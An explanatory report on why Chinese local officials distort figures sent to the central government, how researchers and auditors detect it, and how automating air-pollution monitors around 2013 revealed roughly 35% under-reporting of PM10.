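# Does AI monitoring solve central governments' problem of distorted reports from local officials?

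## Why do central governments receive distorted reports from local officials?

Central governments set targets for growth, debt or clean air, and rely on local officials to carry out the policies and report the results. They use these reports both to learn what is happening in the country and to decide which officials to promote. Local officials therefore have a reason to make their results look better than they are, and central governments have trouble noticing because they cannot watch everything themselves.

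Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent whose actions it cannot fully see and whose interests differ from its own. If either condition is removed, the problem disappears. In government, the principal is the centre, the national government or ruling party leadership that sets targets and wants true information. The agents are local officials, who carry out policy in provinces, cities, counties and townships and report on it. The problem exists in every large state, but most of the evidence comes from China, partly because its centre relies so heavily on figures from local officials. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, points out that Beijing also has few other ways to learn of bad news, such as a free press or open protest.

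### China's tiers and the contest for promotion

Mainland China has four tiers of government below Beijing: 31 provincial-level units, prefectures (usually called cities), roughly 3,000 counties and urban districts, and townships. Reports move up one tier at a time, and officials at each tier depend on the tier above for their careers.

The incentive is clearest at the county level. As Nian describes it, a party secretary runs personnel and politics there, a magistrate runs the economy, and superiors judge both heavily on the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the county produces. The county is also the lowest level at which China calculates GDP. The county's leaders control the staff and budget of the local statistics bureau that calculates it, so they can influence the figure used to judge them. They can tell the bureau to invent a number, press firms to overstate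 their income, collect extra tax from firms and refund it later, or count the output of firms' subsidiaries elsewhere.

Local leaders also compete for promotion, so false reports by others hurt an honest leader's chances. A county that honestly reports 6% growth looks worse than a neighbour that falsely reports 8%.

Beijing has tried to make officials' evaluations depend less on GDP. According to China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance*, the criteria for judging officials have widened gradually since 2012. But Ji, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, found that officials commonly believe their prospects still depend on the local economy. New targets also give officials a reason to falsify other figures. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) explains that growth in government revenue and the ratio of debt to revenue now count in officials' evaluations,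 and counties and townships often have to reach a revenue target before they receive subsidies from higher levels of government. The 2026 national audit found that 21 provinces and municipalities had together inflated a year's revenue by 60 billion yuan by sending money to public bodies and state-owned companies and taking it back as tax or other income.

### Falsification, omission and gaming

Reports can mislead in three ways, and a monitor that stops one may not stop another. Local government debt illustrates all three. Much of this debt is "hidden" because companies set up by a local government borrow on its behalf and keep the loans off its books. In 2023 China's central government listed the most indebted of these companies and ordered them to clear their hidden debts and leave the list by June 2027.

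Falsification is reporting a figure or claim that the official knows is untrue. In December 2024, Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, told higher authorities that two of its financing companies had cleared all their hidden debt. The companies still had hidden debt, according to an official notice that Beijing Normal University (2026) reprinted.

Omission means leaving true but damaging information out of a report. Auditors found that some financing companies had deleted records from the government's debt monitoring system.

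Gaming means improving a measured figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Other companies "repaid" their old hidden debt by taking out new debt. The old loans did disappear from the list, but the localities owed as much as before.

Trivium China's *Audit finds widespread manipulation of hidden debt data* (2026) reports that auditors checked 142 financing companies in ten provinces and found that nine, or about 6%, had left the list without meeting the conditions. Because these were spot checks, that share depends on where the auditors looked and is a poor estimate of the national rate.

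Real cases often mix the categories. Nanning, a regional capital in southern China, inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, about $417 million. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes the method. The city had earlier given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then priced the plots at 840,000 to 500 million yuan each and collected the money as land fees. The finance department booked the fees as revenue and returned them to the companies as "compensation". One plot went through this loop as many as 18 times. Officials had rewritten the land documents, which is falsification, but the payments did take place, so a computer reading the city's bank account would have recorded genuine deposits.

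### How small distortions compound

Small exaggerations at each tier of government can compound into a large error by the time a figure reaches the centre. Suppose the true figure is 100 and each of four tiers adds 5% to the number it receives. The township reports 105, the county 110.3, the prefecture 115.8 and the province 121.6. Beijing receives a figure almost 22% too high, although each official could describe their own change as rounding up.

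Omission also compounds, reducing the amount of bad news at each tier. If each of four tiers passes on four out of five pieces of bad news it receives, about 41% reaches the top.

This arithmetic assumes that no tier corrects the one below. That is pessimistic, but officials do have a reason not to make corrections. Superiors judge a prefecture's leaders on figures built from their counties' figures, so exposing a county's exaggeration lowers the prefecture's own score. The central government could reduce all reported figures by a standard amount, but that would punish honest officials and give them a reason to start inflating theirs.

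### A model of how much an official exaggerates

A small model separates the forces at work. Let *m* be the amount by which an official exaggerates, in whichever direction looks good: upwards for growth, downwards for pollution. Each unit of exaggeration brings a gain *B*, through promotion or money. Inspectors catch the official with probability *p*, and the official then pays a penalty *F* for each unit. Faking also costs effort, and each further unit costs more than the last, because a bigger lie needs more forged documents and more people to keep quiet. Write that cost as *km*²/2, so that the next unit always costs *km*. The official's expected payoff is

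*Bm* − *pFm* − *km*²/2

and the official keeps exaggerating until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

*m* = (*B* − *pF*)/*k*.

If *pF* is larger than *B*, the official reports honestly. With *k* fixed at 4, some values are:

| Case | *B* | *F* | *p* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Strong monitoring | 10 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Strong monitoring, higher stakes | 14 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
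| Weak monitoring, heavy penalty | 10 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 40% cuts exaggeration by three quarters. If the centre then puts more weight on the target, raising *B* from 10 to 14, two thirds of that improvement is lost. Monitoring changes only *p*, but exaggeration depends just as much on *B*, which the centre's targets set, and *F*, which its punishments set. Quadrupling the penalty without improving monitoring would have reduced exaggeration as much as quadrupling the chance of detection.

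Nian develops a fuller version for a study of survey teams that answer to the national statistics bureau instead of to the county. In it, two county leaders compete for one promotion, and each divides limited effort between stimulating the economy and faking its growth. Leaders fake more when promotion brings a larger reward or they care more about their careers, and less when detection is more likely or punishment is harsher. Because their effort is limited, less faking means more real effort. The chance of detection is the product of how good the inspectors are at finding manipulation and how well local institutions let them work. Where inspectors collude with the leaders they are watching, which is one form of capture, greater skill or better instruments would do little to improve detection.

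The model also helps interpret Beijing's actions in 2026, when leadership teams from province down to township were due for replacement and the prizes were therefore large. In January, Xi Jinping told senior officials that wrong views of performance came from personal or small-group interests and led to deception and vanity projects (Zhejiang Daily, 2026). In February, Beijing began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct view" of performance, and Xi conceded that many prominent problems remained after years of effort (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Such teaching might raise *k* a little if it makes officials feel guiltier about lying. When he closed the campaign in August, Xi also called for inspections, audits, statistical supervision and better ways of assessing officials (China Daily, *Impact of Party-wide campaign lauded*, 2026). Those measures would affect *p* and *B*.

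Trivium China's analysts doubt that much will change. National audits have found the same practices for several years running, which the analysts attribute to unchanged incentives. This is an interpretation, since audits show what officials did but not why. But it fits both the model and the Nanning case. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) describes cities under heavy pressure to meet targets while a property slump destroys the land income they relied on.

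### Why fear makes it worse

Dictators face a more severe form of this problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, and so the less he knows. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

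Wintrobe wrote about a ruler's subjects in general. His argument also applies to officials, who have more to lose than most subjects and whose job is to report.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a ruler is initially 30% confident of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws cheering crowds. If an unpopular ruler in a mild regime would draw them 10% of the time, cheers raise the ruler's confidence to 81%. In a frightening regime, where an unpopular ruler would draw them 90% of the time, cheers raise it only to 32%.

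Gehlbach and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily make a repressive ruler less safe, because repression also makes it easier to send out the security forces, and a very repressive ruler can do so whether or not a threat exists. Rulers are in danger at intermediate levels of repression, where they trust the applause and are sometimes wrong. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania made this mistake in 1989, when a crowd that party officials had assembled began to jeer, and he was dead within four days. Security forces can protect a poorly informed ruler against threats to power, but they cannot make up for not knowing how much grain a county has harvested.

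In the worst known case, local officials competed in claiming impossible grain yields to please Mao Zedong during the Great Leap Forward, his drive for sudden industrial and farm growth from 1958. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents these claims and connects them to the famine of 1959 to 1961, which the central government took two years to recognise and relieve in an organised way.

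In the exaggeration model, fear affects both *F* and *B*. A harsh ruler punishes lies, which raises *F*, but usually punishes bad results too, which raises *B* because officials who exaggerate can escape the punishment for an honest bad figure. If both punishments become 50% harsher, so that *B* rises from 10 to 15 and *F* from 20 to 30, exaggeration rises from 2 to 3 with detection at 10%. Harsher punishment improves reporting only when it falls more heavily on lying than on bad results.

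### What a monitoring system would have to do

To solve the problem, a system must measure the right thing, send the measurement to the central government unaltered, have someone or something interpret it correctly, and lead to action. If it fails at any one of these, the central government is no better off than before.

Nanning's land fees show how little a direct data feed can achieve alone. A feed from the treasury would have given Beijing accurate figures for the fees, but not shown that the city was no richer, because the money went back out as compensation. Someone would still have had to connect the two flows and then act on the finding. It is doubtful that anyone would have acted, since auditors have been describing the same trick for years.

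Of the three kinds of technology governments have tried, two are mainly ways of getting data to the centre unaltered. In automated monitoring, instruments such as hourly air sensors record readings and send them to the centre without an official handling them. In direct reporting, firms, hospitals or clinics type their data straight into a national database. The reasoning behind direct reporting, as *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (Gao, 2016) describes it, is that if officials distort data as it passes from level to level, the centre should collect the raw data itself. Direct reporting bypasses the intermediate levels of government but still relies on a person to enter the data, often someone local officials can pressure.

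AI monitoring means using machine learning, software that learns patterns from many examples, to read, combine or cross-check data and so detect misreporting or misconduct. It is mostly a way of interpreting data. A program that compared land fees with compensation payments across every city in China might have detected Nanning's loop early. But it would still have depended on the records that people and instruments supplied, some of which Nanning's officials had rewritten. Researchers have measured the effects of sensors and direct data links far more often than those of AI.

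## How much do local officials falsify, and how is it detected?

The best estimates suggest that official figures overstate China's economic growth by one or two percentage points a year. In some counties and firms, inspectors have found figures several times too large. Neither finding shows the full extent of falsification, because nobody can count the cases that went undetected.

The best way to test a report is to compare it with an independent benchmark, a measure that the reporting officials cannot influence. Where none exists, researchers look for patterns that honest figures would be unlikely to produce. None of this work needed AI; researchers relied mostly on published statistics, and inspectors on documents and visits.

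### Comparing growth with electricity use and night lights

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". According to their leaked cable, he preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so both have a reason to record these figures accurately.

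*Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) tests for falsified GDP by subtracting each province's growth in electricity use from its reported GDP growth. A growing economy normally uses more electricity, and officials have less reason to fake electricity figures, which attract much less attention than GDP. The gap alone is weak evidence of faking, since a province that moves from steelmaking into banking will produce more while using less power. Wallace therefore checked whether the gap widened in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary. Faking should increase in those years because the outgoing leader may want a promotion and the new one an early success.

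In annual data for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, the gap was about one percentage point wider in years with a change of leader. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, the difference was roughly 1.2 to 1.5 points. Wallace notes that this is enough to turn a middling growth rate of 10% into a leading one of 11.5%.

The annual estimate has a standard error of about half a point, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as two points. Leaders might also actually stimulate the economy around a handover, through spending that uses little electricity. Wallace checked the most likely channels, services and construction, and the pattern remained, but this does not rule out every explanation other than falsification. The test also misses steady exaggeration because it measures only the extra exaggeration in sensitive years, so a province that added two points every year would show no effect.

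Holz (2014), in *The quality of China's GDP statistics*, doubts that energy and freight figures are reliable benchmarks for GDP. In the late 1990s China's energy use grew much more slowly than its reported GDP, and several economists took this as a sign of falsification. But the energy figures covered mainly the firms that reported directly to the statistical authorities, and the authorities redefined that group in 1998. The freight figures left out a growing share of traffic, so they showed stagnation while petroleum use in transport grew at double-digit rates. Wallace's design is less exposed to this problem, because a national change in definitions would affect provinces both with and without new leaders.

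Officials can also interfere with a benchmark once they know people watch it. In 2012 the New York Times reported that local officials had forced power plant managers to hide the extent of a slowdown from Beijing. Holz cites an energy specialist who thought this was hardly feasible at the five biggest power companies, which generated half of China's electricity. Smaller producers might manage it for a while, but their figures would eventually have to match their fuel and financial accounts.

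Satellite images of lights at night are safer because county officials cannot edit them. Places generally get brighter as they get richer, but the relationship is loose. A new road with street lamps shows up clearly, while a software company hardly shows up at all, and older satellite sensors could not distinguish between degrees of brightness in city centres. Economists therefore use lights to compare large groups of places over many years, but lights are too imprecise to correct a single county's GDP. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) uses them to estimate that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, though it studies figures from national governments, not local ones.

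### Looking for results just above the target

Companies report small profits much more often than small losses, and accountants have long suspected that managers adjust the figures to avoid reporting a loss. In a preliminary paper, *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2014) looked for a similar pattern in Chinese local governments' growth figures. They compared the growth targets that provinces and prefectures announced from 2002 to 2012 with the growth later reported. Without manipulation, narrow misses should be about as common as narrow successes.

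Among prefectures, 118 results met or narrowly beat the target and 12 narrowly missed it. Among provinces, the counts were 17 and 4. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least as favourable as the provinces' would occur about once in 280 times, and one as favourable as the prefectures' would practically never occur.

An even split of the 130 prefecture results would put 65 on each side of the threshold, so officials seem to have inflated roughly 53 of them to cross it, each by only a small amount. The test works well for detecting many small falsifications, but it can't detect a single large one, such as a prefecture that grew by 5% and reported 12%.

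Bunching can also have a less dishonest cause, because an official who is slightly short of the target in autumn can raise growth by ordering more roads. To separate this from faking, Lv and colleagues used Li's three indicators to estimate how much of the reported growth reflected real activity. The jump at the target came mainly from the part that the indicators did not explain, which suggests faking. But they also found jumps where public spending or bank lending had risen sharply, so some officials probably did use extra spending or lending to reach the target. Holz's doubts about energy and freight data apply to the estimate of real activity, but not to the bunching itself.

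The pattern was stronger where governors had no political connections to the central government and so depended more on their results. It was also stronger from 2008 to 2012, when the economy slowed and good results became harder to achieve honestly. Both findings fit the idea that officials exaggerate more when they have more to gain from it.

### Checking the digits

Benford's law describes the first digits found in many large collections of numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

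log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30.1% begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The reason is easiest to see in something that grows by a constant percentage. At 10% a year, a firm's sales take more than seven years to rise from 100 to 200, and begin with a 1 for all that time. They take about 13 months to get from 900 to 1,000.

People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly, so a large set of figures that departs from Benford's law is worth checking. This test requires numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as the sales of thousands of firms, so it does not work for growth rates, which mostly fall in a narrow range.

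A more serious weakness here is that the test misses figures that have all been inflated by the same proportion. If a set of numbers follows Benford's law, it still does after every number is multiplied by 1.1, so a province that pads every figure by 10% will pass. The test can catch officials who make numbers up, but most of the incentives in Chinese local government favour inflating real ones.

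Holz tested the first and second digits of China's official GDP data against Benford's law and found few anomalies. Holz concluded that either the National Bureau of Statistics makes little use of its ample opportunities to falsify data, or its statisticians know about such regularities when they falsify it. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since textbooks on detecting fraud commonly cover Benford's law.

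### Adding up the provinces

The simplest check is to add the GDP of all the provinces and compare the sum with the national figure. For many years the sum was larger. Lv and colleagues cite a gap of 12.56% for the first half of 2014. Wallace reports that provincial growth rates also tended to be higher than the national rate.

Some of the gap is unintentional, since two provinces may both count the output of a company that operates in both. The comparison also cannot identify which provinces exaggerate, but it does show that the National Bureau of Statistics did not simply believe the figures it received. Lv and colleagues found the same pattern at lower tiers, where the growth a government reported was always below the weighted average of the growth its subordinate regions reported. Higher tiers seem to know about the exaggeration and remove some of it, so small exaggerations compound less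 on their way up than they would if every tier passed on what it received.

It is harder to know how much the national statistics bureau should remove from local figures. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), calculated that the bureau's corrections had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The gap between the local and national figures came from industrial output and, on the spending side, from investment, both of which local leaders' superiors reward.

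To check whether the bureau's corrections were large enough, the four economists estimated output again from value-added tax and from indicators such as electricity use and night lights. Firms pay value-added tax on the difference between their sales and their purchases, so a firm that exaggerates its output to please a mayor has a reason not to do so on its tax return. The corrections looked roughly right until about 2008 and too small afterwards. The economists concluded that official figures overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year from then until 2016. If they are right, local exaggeration grew faster than the bureau's corrections.

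The estimate assumes a fairly stable relationship between tax and output, so tax cuts or weaker enforcement would make growth look slower than it was, and fake tax payments would make it look faster. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* describes local governments that encouraged firms to issue invoices for sales that never happened, taxed the imaginary income and returned the money as subsidies. A source in a city tax bureau said that local tax bureaus did this widely until 2016, while national bureaus never did, because an online invoice system connected them directly to the central government and major companies.

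Holz shows why none of these estimates should be trusted to the decimal point. China's average annual growth from 1992 to 2004 ranges from 9.2% to 10.9%, depending on which official revisions and price adjustments one uses. That range is about as wide as the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues report. Holz also re-examined economist Thomas Rawski's well-known estimate that China grew 5.7% in 1998, compared with the official 7.8%. With revised official price data, Rawski's method gives 7.2%.

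Holz finds no compelling evidence that the national bureau falsifies national GDP, but calls the evidence of falsification by local officials abundant. The disagreement is about how much of the local falsification remains in the national figure.

### What inspectors have found

Statistical tests can find suspicious patterns, but inspectors can also identify who falsified the data, because they compare a claim with the documents, firms and building sites behind it. The discrepancies they find are often large. In one county in Hunan province, Caixin Global reports, 39 companies claimed a combined output of 4.4 billion yuan when the real figure was 580 million. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, Li Keqiang's old province, admitted that its cities and counties had commonly falsified fiscal data between 2011 and 2014.

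Firms do not always take part in falsification willingly. The National Bureau of Statistics found in 2018 that staff of local statistics bureaus had told firms to fabricate figures, and had sometimes filled in the false information themselves. About 200 firms in five provincial-level regions had submitted seriously exaggerated data, according to Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018).

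Such cases, like the spot checks on hidden debt, are a poor guide to the national rate, partly because the centre publishes the ones it wants other officials to notice. Holz mentions inspectors in Guangdong who found output exaggerated fourfold, but the finding covered only 71 of the 249 enterprises in a single township.

Beijing published an unusually steady series of cases in 2026. In a notice on 28 June, it reported that Nanning had invented 2.83 billion yuan in revenue by charging state-owned companies for land and handing the money back. The companies had already used the land for public projects and infrastructure, and they paid the charges from their own funds, according to the notice, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *Three Cases of Skewed Views of Political Performance* (2026). Luo's *Guangxi Holds a Special Meeting of Party Secretaries* (2026) reports that the region's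 party leadership called the affair extremely vile and ordered checks on Guangxi's other cities.

The same notice shows that false reports can do harm beyond distorting the figures. Officials in a new district of Jiuquan, in Gansu province, wanted a water landscape for a sports park. They described the footpaths as maintenance roads and the project as flood drainage and pollution control, and obtained 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds. They spent 38.16 million of it on planted islands, viewing platforms and similar features, which seriously obstructed floodwater. In Xiaoshan, the Hangzhou district that falsely reported clearing two companies' hidden debt, 738 million yuan of that debt was new borrowing that Beijing had already forbidden.

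A district of Nanjing, in eastern China, bought export data from other places to improve its position in the rankings, according to an April 2026 notice. The city's departments had scored districts on their trade figures without verifying them. Chinascope, a digest of Chinese news, describes a similar fraud in which shell companies licensed for foreign trade buy records of other firms' exports from customs brokers and present them as their own. Local governments that want higher export figures then pay the shell companies a reward. In one inland province, defendants allegedly collected more than 100 million yuan this way.

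Buying exports would defeat most of the methods described so far. The goods may be real and may have left China. If customs records each shipment once, the national total and the sum of the provinces are both correct, and only the location is false.

Nanjing found at least one such problem after the notice by comparing records that different agencies already held. *Nanjing, Jiangsu: Rectifying Disorder in Foreign Trade* (Ling and Shen, 2026) reports that tax officials alerted the city's commerce bureau to a suspicious trading company on 11 May. The agencies checked its actual business and its social insurance records, among other things. On 29 May they confirmed that something was wrong, and the city removed 85.12 million yuan of trade from its statistics for the first half of the year. The check apparently only required several departments to look at the same firm. Ling and Shen write for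 Xinhua and largely relay the city's own account of its reforms, so their article is better evidence that the check was possible than that Nanjing now performs it reliably.

Xinhua's *Three Typical Cases of Formalism* (2026), a notice from November, describes Suning county in Hebei province, which had targets for attracting investment from other provinces. Just before each assessment, officials asked local firms to take on small outside shareholders, one of whom invested 1,000 yuan for a 0.02% stake. The county counted 17 such projects. This was gaming the target with real shareholders and real investments. Nearby Qing county went further and produced false bank records for online retailers. Inspectors examined five of the larger retailers and found that four had submitted false figures.

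Both counties belong to the city of Cangzhou, which set high growth targets and ranked its counties frequently but, like Nanjing, did not verify the results. According to the notice, the state-owned postal service in Heilongjiang province also gave customers discounts on international deliveries but recorded the full price as income, which inflated its reported income by 87.72 million yuan in under three years.

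In January 2026, Beijing exposed false figures from Henan province for investment from other provinces. Henan responded instead by ceasing to collect, score and rank the figure, according to *Henan: Correcting False Data Reports* (Wu, 2026). Authorities disciplined 25 party members and officials, according to SinoInsider (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics. Abolishing a target removes officials' reason to lie about it, but it also leaves the central government without that figure, so it is worthwhile only if the figure was of little use.

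Local officials have continued to falsify data despite publicity. Zhangzhou, for example, was still falsifying industrial output in 2026. In *Investigate the "Fake Rectification" Behind Fake Numbers*, a commentary for the party newspaper People's Daily, Zhang (2026) complains that places such as Zhangzhou made a show of correcting the problem and in some cases rewarded offenders.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

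The false harvest reports from 1958 onward did far more damage than any of these cases, because the centre used them to decide how much grain to take for the cities. If a county harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, an accurate report leaves the county with 70 tonnes. A report of 150 tonnes leaves it with 55, and a report of 200 leaves it with 40. Wallace cites an estimate of about thirty million deaths from the famine that followed, though other Great Leap policies also contributed to it.

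*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), by the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen, compares provinces by the rank of their leaders to explain why some took so much more grain from their farmers than others. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who had no vote. Alternate members could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater power and privileges. Full members had less to strive for, since the next step was the Politburo and very few reached it.

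Provinces under alternate members took about 3% more of the harvest in excess grain, and their excess death rate was higher by roughly 1.1 per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that political rank alone accounts for about 17% of the excess death rate. They measured grain taken rather than false reporting, and a leader could have taken too much grain without falsifying anything. But the result makes it difficult to blame the disaster only on fanaticism or Mao's personal influence, because both groups were exposed to these and the leaders with more to gain took more grain.

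### Cases outside China

Officials in Soviet Uzbekistan also inflated cotton harvests in the 1970s and early 1980s, under the republic's long-serving party leader Sharof Rashidov. Moscow set high targets and paid for what the republic reported. Farms reported cotton they had not grown, processing plants certified it, and officials at textile mills elsewhere in the Soviet Union took bribes to sign for deliveries that never arrived. Moscow paid out billions of roubles. A large investigation began in 1983, and in 1988 a court imprisoned Yuri Churbanov, the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, for taking bribes. The exact size of the fraud is uncertain, partly because critics accused the chief investigators of forcing confessions.

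In principle, Moscow had a good check on the farms' reports because someone had to receive the cotton. The fraud survived because its organisers bribed the receivers too. Comparing two sets of records helps only if the same people don't control both.

Payment for results has also distorted figures that governments send to foreign donors. From 2000 the vaccine alliance GAVI, which funds immunisation in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys, in which interviewers question parents and look at vaccination cards. Governments in the programme had reported 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million.

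Some of the difference was unintentional. Clinics lose records, and a country that underestimates its number of children will overestimate the share it has vaccinated. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman's *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015) therefore compares the rewarded vaccine with the measles vaccine, for which GAVI paid no such reward. Poor record-keeping should affect both. In the African countries studied, exaggeration grew for the rewarded vaccine relative to the measles vaccine after the payments began, which is strong evidence that the reward changed the reports.

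Elections and a free press do not remove the problem either. The United States government runs hospitals for veterans, and in the early 2010s it wanted them to see new patients within 14 days. Waiting times counted towards managers' bonuses and pay rises. In 2014 the hospital system's inspector general examined the records of 226 patients in Phoenix, Arizona. Local managers had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but the true average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list.

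In a national audit that followed the Phoenix case, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a different date from the one the patient had asked for. Wallace argues that democracies restrain this kind of manipulation because it is more likely to be exposed there. The end of the Phoenix case supports this view better than the beginning. Sam Foote, a doctor at the hospital, complained to the inspector general and then told journalists. By the time he spoke publicly, he had retired and no longer depended on the managers he was accusing. The cabinet secretary responsible resigned about five weeks after the story became national news.

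## Did automatic air monitors give Beijing true readings?

In Phoenix, the true waiting times came out because a doctor complained. China's central government tried to get true air pollution figures without relying on anyone's honesty. Between 2012 and 2014, it made cities connect their monitoring stations directly to a national network. Reported pollution immediately jumped by about 35%, although the air seems to have been no dirtier. The monitoring was automated but used almost no AI, and it is the strongest evidence that technology can stop local officials from falsifying a figure.

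### What changed between 2012 and 2014

The most important measure was PM10, airborne particles under 10 micrometres across. China combined it with two gases, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, into a daily index, and a day with an index of 100 or less was a "Blue Sky Day". Superiors considered the number of Blue Sky Days when they assessed a city's officials. The city's own environmental bureau collected the readings and passed them up, and nobody validated them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or days, or report a lower number.

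In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings from its own monitor. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles under 2.5 micrometres across, and its readings typically looked worse than the official ones. By October 2012 Beijing was testing real-time reporting at nearly all of its 35 stations, according to Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public*. Dialogue Earth also found that the Chinese station nearest the embassy often reported PM10 levels lower than the PM2.5 levels for the same place. PM10 includes PM2.5, so at least one of the figures must have been wrong.

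The central government tightened its air quality standards in 2012 and ordered cities to automate their monitoring in three waves. The first 74 cities had until 1 January 2013, another 116 until 1 January 2014, and the remaining 177 until November 2014. Stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, so a bureau could no longer edit them first. Software raised an alert when nearby stations gave inconsistent readings. The public could see the hourly figures on government websites and phone apps.

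Air quality began to matter more for officials' careers at about the same time. Li Keqiang, by then premier, declared a "war on pollution" in 2014, and VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution* lists cleaner air among the key targets the government began using to evaluate and promote officials. In the exaggeration model, *p* and *B* both rose, so lying became harder but officials had more reason to do it.

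### The jump on the day of automation

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had published readings both before and after they automated. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off, in this case the day a city joined the new reporting network. Pollution varies with the wind and the season, but joining the network should not suddenly change it. If the readings jump that day and actual pollution does not, the reporting must have changed.

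The economists fitted one line to the readings from before automation and another to those from after it, giving more weight to the days closest to the change. They adjusted for the season, the weather and lasting differences between stations. Their estimate is the gap between the two lines on the day of automation.

The gap was 34.9 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), with a plausible range of about 24 to 46, according to the longer working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019). The 35% figure expresses this gap as a share of the average reading after automation, 99.5 µg/m³. As a share of the 2012 average, about 85 µg/m³, it is 41%. Extrapolating from earlier research on long-term exposure, the economists calculate that a permanent difference of this size would shorten the average life in China by more than two years.

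Readings at some stations changed greatly. At one in Shijiazhuang, a northern industrial city, they rose from about 100 µg/m³ to between 200 and 800. At another, in Zhuzhou in Hunan province, they had averaged an implausibly clean 11 µg/m³ with hardly any variation, then became several times higher. Readings changed little at a station in Beijing and another in the southern port of Beihai.

To see whether the rise lasted, Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that automated on 1 January 2013 with cities that waited until 1 January 2014. They matched each station in the first group with the nearest one in the second. Over the following year, reported PM10 was 24% to 32% higher in the newly automated cities. The estimate for the second half of that year is imprecise, and in µg/m³ it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The yearly averages show the lasting change more clearly. The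 satellite column shows aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight airborne particles block.

| Year | Reported PM10 (µg/m³) | Satellite haze |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 87.3 | 0.60 |
| 2012 | 85.1 | 0.56 |
| 2013 | 112.0 | 0.56 |
| 2014 | 106.4 | 0.55 |
| 2015 | 94.0 | 0.51 |
| 2016 | 87.7 | 0.46 |

Satellites recorded an 18% fall in haze between 2012 and 2016, but the official figures for those two years show no improvement.

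### Could something else explain it?

Cities kept their old PM10 instruments and methods, so the jump probably did not come from new instruments, which could have caused one without any dishonesty. Most of the money went on equipment for pollutants the cities had not measured before, such as PM2.5 and ozone.

Dirtier air is a more serious possibility, because most of the cities automated on 1 January, in the most polluted season. The first deadline also fell just before a notorious smog, when the embassy's monitor in Beijing showed 755 on a scale meant to end at 500. Some of the rise in early 2013 was real. Readings in the newly automated cities rose by about 60 µg/m³ in the first two months after automation, but by only 31 µg/m³ after the economists removed changes common to all cities. The smog cannot explain this remaining rise, and the second wave of cities, which automated up to a year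 later, showed an even larger jump than the first.

Haze measured by satellite did not jump when the monitors were automated, and neither did the readings at the US embassy and consulates in five cities. The satellite estimate is precise enough to make a rise in haze of more than about 6% unlikely. But it is weaker evidence than that precision suggests, because satellite haze follows ground readings loosely. At a single station over time, the correlation between the two is only about 0.12 after adjusting for weather and season.

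The reform also raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of valid readings to 20. Suppose a day has 12 hours at 80 µg/m³ and 12 at 160, for a true average of 120. Under the old rule, a bureau could leave out all 12 dirtier hours and report 80. Under the new rule, it could leave out only four of them and report 112.

To check whether the rule alone produced the jump, Greenstone and colleagues looked separately at stations with few missing readings in the year before automation. Where at most 10% were missing, the jump was 56 µg/m³, though with a wide margin of error. In broader groups, it was between 27 and 37 µg/m³. But the test uses daily averages, so it can detect missing days but not missing hours within a day. Part of the jump may still come from the stricter rule. That matters to a government deciding which parts of the reform to copy, though a 20-hour minimum would be hard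 to enforce without live readings.

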